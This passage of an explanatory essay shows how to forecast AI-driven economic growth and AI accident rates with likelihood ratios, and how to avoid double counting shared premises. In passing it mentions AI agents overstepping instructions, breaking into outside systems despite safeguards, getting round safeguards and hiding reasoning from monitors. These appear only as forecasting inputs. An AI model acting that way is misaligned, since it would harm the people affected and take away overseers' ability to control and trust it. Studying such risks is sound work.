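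The calculation uses Bayes' rule in odds form. Every system starts with a probability of one sixth, or odds of 1 to 5. The evidence about language models from 2024 had a likelihood ratio of 0.43, which lowered the probability to 8%. For humans, the ratio was about 28, which raised it to 85%. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking these probabilities literally, since the starting figure is largely arbitrary. They are more confident in the direction of each change and in how the systems rank.

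At each level, the model treats pieces of evidence as independent once the thing they are evidence for is known. Shiller and colleagues call this assumption "unrealistic" because many indicators have a common cause, and say it risks double counting. They think the structure limits the double counting, since overlapping indicators affect the result only through the same intermediate feature. This is an example of the shared-premise limit. Ten tests of intelligence can at most establish that a system is intelligent, so together they can't support the conclusion more than intelligence itself does.

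One level up, the model has no such limit and treats the 20 features as separate contributions. Training on human writing might make a chatbot seem both intelligent and self-aware, and the model would count these separately. The model can also make the opposite error, because it can't yet represent theories on which certain features count only in combination. Each uncertain indicator is also set at random to present or absent, independently of the others. Shiller and colleagues think this understates how often related indicators would all be present or all be absent, and so makes the results less extreme than they should be.

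They kept the independence assumption because dependence is hard to specify and slow to compute, and because extra parameters could fit the model to noise. Without independence, a modeller would need a probability for each of the million or so combinations of 20 features, both for conscious systems and for unconscious ones. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves something similar about learning from past cases how best to combine experts. The number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of experts if they may depend on each other in any way, but a manageable number is enough for any number of experts if they are conditionally independent.

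Kahn simulated ten forecasters and compared several ways of combining their forecasts. Assuming independence did as well as the best method when the forecasters were independent, but its accuracy fell steeply as he raised the correlation between them and added more forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, a simple average of their probabilities did as well as any other method he tried.

A rough calculation suggests that overlap between indicators would weaken the model's strongest conclusions most. Suppose overlap meant that all the evidence deserved only half its weight on the logarithmic scale. The ratio for 2024 language models would move from 0.43 to 0.66, and their probability of being conscious from 8% to 12%. The ratio for humans would fall from 28 to about 5, and their probability from 85% to 52%. The evidence would still count against consciousness in language models and for it in humans,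 and humans would still rank higher. This supports the caution of Shiller and colleagues about what to take from the model. But it assumes that the indicators for and against consciousness overlap to a similar degree. If the indicators against consciousness in language models overlapped much more than those in favour, correcting for the overlap could make the evidence favour consciousness.

With only five features, a forecaster of AI's effects can do better than assume they are independent. Assuming independence, she needs ten probabilities, two for each feature, one if the base rate fails and one if it holds. Allowing for every possible kind of dependence would take 62. Allowing for a single shared premise takes twelve, and in the example the two extra guesses changed the answer from 65% to 25%.

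## Two forecasts worked through

A forecaster who knows which claims depend on each other can estimate probabilities for a specific question. This section works through two forecasts, one about economic growth and one about accidents, because the same five claims affect them in very different ways. The historical figures are real, but the forecaster's probabilities and likelihood ratios are invented, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

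### World output

Will world output grow by more than 10% in any year before 2050? She first has to exclude rebounds from disasters, which could push growth above 10% without anything new having happened. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) excludes these from its definition of explosive growth. It also counts only output that statistical agencies measure at least as well as agencies in rich countries do today. She adopts both conditions.

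According to Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*, world output grew by an average of 3.46% a year from 1961 to 2024. Growth was highest in 1964, at 6.6%, and lowest in 2020, at −2.8%. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, the economic historian Angus Maddison put growth at 3.9% a year from 1950 to 1998 and 1.6% from 1820 to 1950. The same book reports that population rose fourfold and income per head by about half between the years 1000 and 1820, so output grew about sixfold, or 0.2% a year.

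Growth has not come close to 10% in any recorded year, but its average has moved to a higher level about twice in a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of another such rise in the 24 years from 2026 to 2049 is about 5%, which she uses as her starting estimate. This could be too high, because the next rise might stop well short of 10%, as the one after 1950 did. It could also be too low, because the wait for the second rise was much shorter than the wait for the first. The apparent number of rises also depends on Maddison's choice of periods.

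### Starting points from past attempts

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out a more systematic way to choose a starting point for forecasting something that has never happened. He applied it to AGI, which he defines in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field began in 1956, so one can treat each year since as a failed attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the attempts as Bernoulli trials, like tosses of a coin whose bias nobody knows. Each failure is a reason to think the next attempt is a little less likely to succeed.

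In the simplest version of the method,

chance of success in the next m attempts = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

- n is the number of failures so far.
- N expresses how hard the task looked at the start, when the first attempt had a 1 in N chance.

For world output, the forecaster can treat each year from 1961 to 2025 as a failed attempt at 10% growth, so n is 65 and m is 24. If the first attempt had an even chance, the formula gives 27%, but nobody in 1961 would have thought 10% growth that likely. A starting chance of 1 in 100 gives 13%, 1 in 400 gives 5%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 2%. Her 5% is therefore equivalent to assuming that 10% growth had a 1 in 400 chance in 1961. With a starting chance that low, the 65 failures hardly matter, since the answer without them would be 5.7%.

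A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation, calls the method useless, objecting that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that its probability means nothing. The objection is strong for AGI, because research does not come in separate attempts. Economic growth can be divided into calendar years, but the probability for the first year is still a guess. The formula is useful mainly for showing how little the record can correct that guess.

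Davidson's own results vary widely for the same reason. He gives AGI about an 8% chance by 2036, but other plausible choices of when the attempts began, what counts as an attempt and how fast to learn from failure give results from 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate is 20%. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reasoned from the inside view instead. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, she gave about an 80% chance that by 2100 AI would be making world output grow by 20% to 30% a year.

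These are different events, though Cotra's seems, if anything, harder to bring about. Moving from 20% to 80% requires a joint likelihood ratio of 16. Five independent reasons with ratios of 1.75 each would be enough, but a single shared premise with a ratio of 3 would not.

### Three ways to count the same list

To keep the arithmetic short, the forecaster applies her ratios directly to the outcome instead of first working out the weight on the inside view. Each ratio must therefore reflect how strongly a claim supports growth above 10%, not just how much it weakens the case for relying on the historical record. Her 5% equals odds of 1 to 19.

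If the five claims were independent and each had a ratio of 2, she would multiply her odds by 32. The odds would become 32 to 19, a 63% chance. If all five were the same reason in different words, she would multiply by 2 only once and get a 10% chance.

Neither treatment fits the growth model, in which automated invention, copying and recursive improvement are steps in one argument. She therefore gives the whole argument a ratio of 4, which is more than she would give any one step alone. She can check this ratio against her estimates for the steps. She keeps the earlier 50% chances that AI will be able to do nearly all AI research and that the loop then speeds up, and adds a 50% chance that the gains spread far enough to push world growth past 10% by 2050. Multiplying the three gives 12.5%. Applying her original 5% chance to the remaining cases brings the total to about 17%, which matches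 the result from a ratio of 4.

Agency gets only 1.2, because the growth argument already includes most of it. RAND, a research organisation, simulated a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace workers completely. Yearly growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World, with a median difference of 2.6. Adding even 3.8 points to the historical average would bring growth to only a little above 7%. RAND presents its results as an upper bound, and part of the difference comes from greater capability, which the forecaster has already counted.

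She gives opacity a ratio of 1, because distrust of AI seems likely to delay growth only slightly. The joint ratio is then 4 × 1.2 × 1 = 4.8, and her forecast is 20%.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% to 13% | 9% to 42% |
| Ratio for the growth argument | 2 to 8 | 11% to 34% |
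| Ratio for agency | 1 to 1.5 | 17% to 24% |
| Ratio for opacity | 0.8 to 1 | 17% to 20% |

The starting probability affects the answer most, followed by the growth argument. This ranking depends on the ranges she tried, because doubling the starting odds has the same effect as doubling any of the ratios. Someone who thought steady growth was very unlikely to continue once AI had general cognitive capability might try ratios as high as 20 for the growth argument, and then the growth argument would matter most.

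Treating the claims as independent would affect the forecast more than any of these changes, and would also magnify small disagreements about each ratio. Five independent ratios of 1.5 would give a forecast of 29%, while five of 3 would give 93%.

In October 2024, a question by Matthew Barnett on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 34% chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050. That takes growth of about 19% a year, so the Metaculus forecasters gave a harder event a higher probability than she gives hers. The gap is a reason to re-examine her inputs. But she shouldn't start from 34% and then apply her ratios, because those forecasters had presumably already considered recursive improvement.

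### What should change the growth forecast

An ordinary year of growth should barely change her forecast. People who expect explosive growth in the 2040s also expect about 3% this year, so such a year has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, with AI-related demand offsetting part of the damage from war in the Middle East, according to the Australian Industry Group (2026). This demand is also helping countries in the technology supply chain, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026). Demand for chips and data centres shows that companies are investing in AI, which they would do whether or not AI could later replace researchers.

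The passing of time has a larger effect. If no year has exceeded 10% by the end of 2035, Davidson's formula lowers her starting figure from 4.9% to 2.9%. Nearly all of that drop comes from having 14 years left instead of 24.

The share of tasks AI has automated would be more informative. In the economic model that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70%. These thresholds are rough because they come from a simulation with default settings, but she could check them long before 2050. She should sharply reduce the ratio for the growth argument if AI were doing 30% of the world's tasks and output were still growing by 4% a year, and raise it if growth had climbed as automation spread.

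Progress inside laboratories can also count as evidence, but only for part of the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, suggests two events that should make planners revise any assumption that AGI is far off: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would raise her 50% for AI's ability to do AI research, but would be little evidence of whether the gains will spread to the rest of the economy.

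### Accidents per use

Her other question is whether serious AI accidents will be rarer, for a given amount of use, in 2035 than in 2025. She counts an accident as serious if it kills someone or does at least $1 million of damage in 2025 dollars. By contrast, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, has used a threshold of $1 million (or 10% of an aircraft's reserve value, if that is lower) since 2005 without adjusting it for inflation, so it has gradually come to count milder accidents. She measures use by how long a person would need to do the same work, because answering one question is hardly comparable to running a project for a week.

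The precedent people usually have in mind is commercial jets. Jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing data reported in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Flying has become roughly twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study*, and a passenger boarding a plane is now about 39 times safer than in 1968–77. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate for the past decade 60% below that of the decade before.

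The early years looked less reassuring at the time. Time (1960) called 1959 the worst year for safety in American commercial aviation, with a record 294 people killed on scheduled passenger planes. The death rate per passenger mile had nearly doubled in a year, although scheduled jets had no fatal accidents. Jets made so few flights in 1959 that one or two crashes anywhere in the world could produce a very high rate for that year, so some of the fall over the next decade may be due to an unusual starting point.

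People chose jets as an example partly because they are a success story, so the forecaster gives AI's accident rate an 80% chance of falling before she considers any of the five claims. The odds that the rate does not fall are 1 to 4. She then gives each claim a ratio for how strongly it supports the rate not falling.

- **Agency gets 2.** The July 2026 incident is her reason for going this high, and the effect of OpenAI's ordinary safeguards is her reason for going no higher.
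- **Opacity gets 1.5.** Companies learn less from failures they can't explain, though they can still count them.
- **The growth argument gets 1.1.** Rapid improvement may bring in new faults before anyone has counted the old ones. It also lets a company correct every copy of a model at once, so the effects nearly cancel.

The chance that the rate doesn't fall starts at 20%. The joint ratio of 3.3 raises it to 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of a fall. Leaving claims off the list affects the two forecasts differently.

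| Claims left out | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance that the accident rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 55% |
| The growth argument | 6% | 57% |
| Agency | 17% | 71% |
| Opacity | 20% | 65% |
| Agency and opacity | 17% | 78% |

Multiplying 2 by 1.5 assumes that agency and opacity are conditionally independent. If they overlapped so much that their combined ratio was only 2, the chance of a fall would be 65%. But hidden reasoning is more dangerous in a system that may be trying to avoid detection, so the combined ratio could also be higher than 3. If it were 4, the chance would be 48%.

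Aviation's experience doesn't settle how much opacity should count. Werfelman describes confidential hazard reporting and formal courses in accident investigation as early safety efforts in the industry. Yet IATA found that countries had properly completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and flying still became safer. African countries completed 19%, and African airlines have the highest accident rate. But airlines from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, have the second-highest rate, even though those countries completed 81% of their reports, the most of any region. Regional differences in wealth and aircraft age could easily hide whatever effect the reports have.

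### Reading the accident record

A single bad year is weak evidence of a worsening trend. Between 2024 and 2025, IATA's accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two crashes accounted for over three-quarters of the 2025 deaths. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) uses ten-year averages because one year may not reflect the longer trend.

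The forecaster can work out how far to trust a shorter record of AI accidents. Suppose the 2025 rate would produce an average of ten serious accidents a year, and she records seven in a year with the same amount of use. If accidents occur at random, the probability of seven is 9% if the rate is unchanged and 10% if it has halved. The likelihood ratio in favour of a halved rate is only 1.16, so she has learned almost nothing about whether the rate has halved. Five accidents would give a ratio of 4.6, and three consecutive years of five accidents would give about 100.

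She also has to decide what to do with accidents that nobody can explain. Boeing records 67 deaths on board in 2025, against IATA's 394. Most of the difference is the Air India crash in June, which killed 241 people on the plane. Boeing and Airbus left it out because investigators had not yet classified its cause. For aircraft, this rule usually just delays the count, since investigators eventually find the cause of most crashes. For opaque AI systems, it could permanently exclude the accidents that best support the opacity claim, and make AI look safer than it is. She should count an accident when it happens, whatever investigators later find.

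Better reporting can mislead her in the opposite direction. If companies disclosed half of their serious accidents in 2025 and all of them in 2035, the recorded rate would double with no change in safety.

Evidence about particular safeguards could arrive sooner than a reliable trend. She should consider a fall in the rate more likely if agents working under ordinary safeguards overstep their instructions less often from one model to the next, while monitors keep catching the same share of deliberately planted misbehaviour. She should consider it less likely if another group of agents breaks into outside systems with those safeguards switched on, or if investigators can't work out why an accident happened.

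### Entering an observation once

Suppose an AI completes a research project of several weeks without help. The news bears on automated invention, agency and, if the project was about AI, recursive improvement. Because only one thing has happened, the forecaster should update only once, based on how much more likely this news would be if growth were going to pass 10% than if it were not. If it would be twice as likely, her growth forecast rises from 20% to 34%. Doubling the odds separately for each of the three features would raise it to 67%.

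She has to judge the same news separately for the accident forecast. A system that can manage a long project may also be better at getting round safeguards and hiding its reasoning. If she thinks the news is 1.3 times as likely in a world where the accident rate doesn't fall as in one where it does, the chance of a fall drops from 55% to 48%. Applying the factor of 1.3 three times, once each for agency, opacity and the growth argument, would lower it to 36%.

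A forecaster can also count the same observation twice by updating on other people's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In one large survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. They argue that the agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent, though they accept that all the methods have serious limitations. But the experts, traders and modellers had all watched the same AI systems improve. If the forecaster has already raised her estimate because of those systems, she should give the changed forecasts only a little extra weight, for whatever their makers know that she doesn't. If monitors began catching a smaller share of planted misbehaviour while the AI systems' capabilities stayed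 the same, that would be new information about opacity, and she could count it separately.

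## Checking for double counting on both sides

Overlapping reasons tend to support the same conclusion, which makes people more confident in it. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to predict students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that scores were highly correlated within one pair and not within the other. Participants were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair.

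They should have been less confident. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.5 with grades (an invented figure). Two unrelated tests would together account for 50% of the variation in grades. If the tests had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, they would account for only 28%, hardly more than the 25% from a single test. But correlated scores usually match, so the student looks consistent and the prediction feels safe. The novelty claims also fit together well, and a forecaster can easily mistake that consistency for support.

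### What people do with repeated information

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) studied this mistake when people knew exactly how their information overlapped. Participants had to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three messages, each the average of A's estimate and another computer's. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the message and subtracting A's estimate.

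In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88, because A's estimate of 12 gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds, even though everyone had passed a quiz on how the messages worked.

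Enke and Zimmermann measured how much people neglected the repetition, on a scale from 0 (correcting for it fully) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68 for people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 for those who saw the plain estimates. Tripling the pay barely changed either median. Most people were near 0 or 1, so they either saw the problem or missed it.

Variations on the experiment suggest why they missed it. With only two computers and one message, the error disappeared, but the message was then the right answer, so people could copy it. Adding two redundant messages brought much of the error back without making the arithmetic harder. Giving people both kinds of round, and telling them to watch which kind they were in, cut the average error from 0.54 to about 0.29. Longer lists therefore make an overlap harder to notice, and looking for it helps. Forecasters have more time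 than these students did, but they don't get a diagram showing which reasons share a premise.

The participants' answers went too far in whichever direction A's estimate pointed, but they were not too high or too low on average. Ignoring overlap can therefore make a forecaster too sure of steady growth as easily as of a break.

### Splitting a possibility into parts

The way someone divides up a possibility also affects how likely it seems. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event more probable when its description names its parts, and less probable when the description of the alternative names the alternative's parts. For example, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although these are the same event. Physicians made the same mistake about a hypothetical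 emergency patient.

In the theory,

judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative)

Support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Suppose a forecaster has 3 units of support for AI speeding up growth and 7 against, so she gives it a 30% chance. If someone names five ways it could happen, and her support for it rises to 5, her estimate becomes 42%. If someone instead names four bottlenecks, and her support against it rises to 12, her estimate falls to 20%. If she hears both lists, her estimate is 29%, almost where she started. A list can also remind her of something she had overlooked, so her first estimate isn't always the better one. But she should break down both sides in similar detail before trusting either number.

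Splitting an argument into steps has the opposite effect. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all succeeding. That figure is right if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and if there is no other route to the same result. Project Cyclops, a NASA study from the early 1970s of how to search for alien life, warned about this kind of calculation. The more steps it listed between a lifeless planet and a technological species, the less likely such a species looked, because the calculation left out the other routes. A sceptic can make the growth argument look hopeless in the same way. If she doubts all ten steps because she thinks AI will stay unreliable, she has counted the same doubt ten times.

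### Asking a language model to weigh the evidence

Forecasters increasingly use language models to combine evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well models handle overlapping evidence. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources, which issued three reports each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models its exact value.

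Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and one source's three reports all agree. The probability that they are right should then be:

- 86% if the reports are independent
- 74% if their correlation is 0.3
- 69% if it is 0.6
- 65% if the second and third only repeat the first

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. Two cheaper models made opposite mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight and counted three copies of one report as nearly three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the starting probability as if there had been no reports.

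Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, telling the model to count each source only once. This nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies. But when the reports were independent but came from the same source, the instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. A note warning against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm but helped little.

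The models did well at arithmetic once they were given the amount of overlap between the reports. Working out which premises five arguments about AI share is much harder. A forecaster should therefore identify the shared premise herself and let the model do the calculation. Asking several models also adds less independent evidence than it seems to, since companies train them on much of the same text.

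### Who went looking for the reasons

The number of arguments on a list depends partly on how hard someone looked for them. AI Impacts reviewed arguments for a sudden jump and collected eleven, while Thorstad made five objections in criticising the idea of an intelligence explosion. We can't infer from those numbers that the case for a jump is twice as strong as the case against an explosion.

Suppose a diligent writer would find five respectable arguments for a break 90% of the time if a break were coming, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Learning that such a list exists then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, which would raise a forecaster's probability of a break from 10% to about 11%. Reading the arguments could still change her mind a lot if some of them were good.

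She also has to allow for arguments that nobody has shown her. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do this. A participant and five computer players each received a number from 50 to 150, and the participant had to estimate the average of the larger set the numbers came from. Players with numbers above 100 joined a high group, and the rest joined a low group. Participants then saw mainly the numbers in their own group. They knew the rule, so they could work out that a number missing from the high group was 70 on average.

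One task gave the participant 130 and showed three other numbers: 130, 150 and 110. These four average 130, but counting the two missing numbers as 70 each lowers the estimate to 110. The true answer was 106. Many participants answered such tasks exactly as if the missing numbers didn't exist. Most could correct the mistake after a hint to think about the players they couldn't see, but hardly anyone revised an answer after seeing that other people disagreed. Enke suggests they were confident in their own approach to the problem.

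People who write about AI also tend to read and talk to others who share their views. The equivalent of the hint is to ask what arguments a capable person would have found by spending the same time on the other side. Answering this is harder than in the experiment, because nobody knows what the average missing argument is worth.

### The sceptic's list

Sceptics also list several obstacles, saying that AI will run short of computing power, training data and electricity, and that regulators will slow it down. Any one of these could keep growth low, so each strengthens the sceptics' case if it could hold AI back even when the others don't.

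Electricity and computing power overlap the most, because AI companies want electricity mainly to run chips. The shortages of electricity, computing power and data also all depend on the premise that developers won't find ways to do the same work with much less. If AI becomes a hundred times more efficient, the same chips and power stations will support much more work, and a model that learns from fewer examples will need less data. Regulation is more separate, because a law requiring a human doctor to sign every prescription applies however efficient the system is.

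Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of keeping growth below 10% (again, these figures are invented). If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 76%. If the three shortages all need the premise about efficiency, and that premise has a 40% chance of being true, that chance falls to 58%. The sceptic still has a good case, but it is much weaker than it would be with four independent reasons.

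A forecaster also has to check whether the base rate already includes the obstacles she expects AI to face. Regulators, shortages and reluctant customers delayed earlier technologies, so the economy's past growth of a few percent a year already reflects those delays. If she starts from that record and then lowers her forecast because regulators will slow AI, she counts the ordinary delays twice. Kahneman's team would have made the same mistake if it had started from the seven to ten years other teams took and added time for illness. She should adjust only for obstacles that are likely to be worse for AI than they were for earlier technologies.

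### Three precedents from one era

Electricity, computers and the internet, which sceptics often cite as technologies that failed to raise the growth rate, amount to fewer than three independent precedents. All of them spread during one long period of fairly steady growth in rich countries, and the internet runs on computers, which run on electricity. Whatever kept growth steady, such as the need for people to do the inventing, probably affected all three.

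Steady growth doesn't show that they had no effect, either. Growth might have slowed without them, and each new technology might have made up for the fading benefits of the one before. In that case, the record would show that steady growth depends on a regular supply of major inventions, and would be weaker evidence about what happens when AI produces the inventions.

One view is that such technologies never speed up growth, and another is that each has an even chance of doing so. Three independent failures would favour the first view by 8 to 1. But if the correlation between the cases is 0.7, the three failures are equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones, and favour the first view by about 2.4 to 1.

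A forecaster would learn more from technologies that spread in other periods, such as printing and steam, though steam may not help the sceptic because it belonged to one of the two great breaks in the growth record. Those who expect another break also have to check whether their evidence is independent. Kremer's theory of population and ideas and Hanson's growth eras are based on much the same history, so someone who cites both is citing two interpretations of one record.

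### Discounting too much

People who have learned to look for overlap can also go too far and dismiss a whole list because its items are related. In the earlier example of five features with a shared premise, someone who dismissed the list would keep her estimate at 10% when the evidence should raise it to 25%. Models told to count independent reports have made the same error.

A shared premise can still be true, as the 1944 experiments on DNA illustrate. Even if AgentMa is right that the case for catastrophic risk depends on a single claim, we still have to estimate how likely that claim is.

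A related mistake is to refute one claimed feature and treat the shared premise as refuted too. Suppose the forecaster in the same example learns that AI has only four of the five features. Because four signs of the premise remain, her probability that AI will soon have general cognitive capability falls only from 99% to 87%, and her probability that the base rate will fail drops from 25% to 22%.

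Refuting one step in an argument defeats the whole argument. But AI might still automate a large share of jobs without the software feedback loop, so refuting the loop would not take the forecast all the way back to the base rate. Similarly, showing that there will be plenty of electricity answers only one of the sceptic's objections.

### Reading a forecast and checking your own

Some of these mistakes are visible in the way people write their forecasts.

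| Sign in the forecast | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Each new reason raises the probability by about as much as the last | Counting a shared premise several times |
| The reply to every objection is that a more capable system would overcome it | Assuming the disputed premise |
| A low base rate, followed by deductions for regulation and slow adoption | Counting delays that the base rate already includes |
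| Several technologies from the same decades, each presented as a separate failure | Treating one era as many precedents |
| "These are all the same argument", with no estimate of how likely it is to be right | Dismissing the list instead of discounting it |
| A refutation of one reason, followed by a return to the base rate | Treating the premise as refuted |

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. Reasons can be independent, for example, and then each of them should move the forecast. A forecaster can check her own work in six steps:

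1. State the outcome, how to measure it and the date.
2. Write beside every reason, on both sides, the most doubtful thing it assumes.
3. Suppose each of those assumptions is false, and see which other reasons fail with it.
4. Estimate each shared premise once, then add only what a reason would still contribute if the premise were settled.
5. Remove any objection that the base rate already includes, and group precedents that come from the same period.
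6. Spend as long looking for reasons on the other side as you spent on your own, then repeat steps 2 to 5 for whatever you find.
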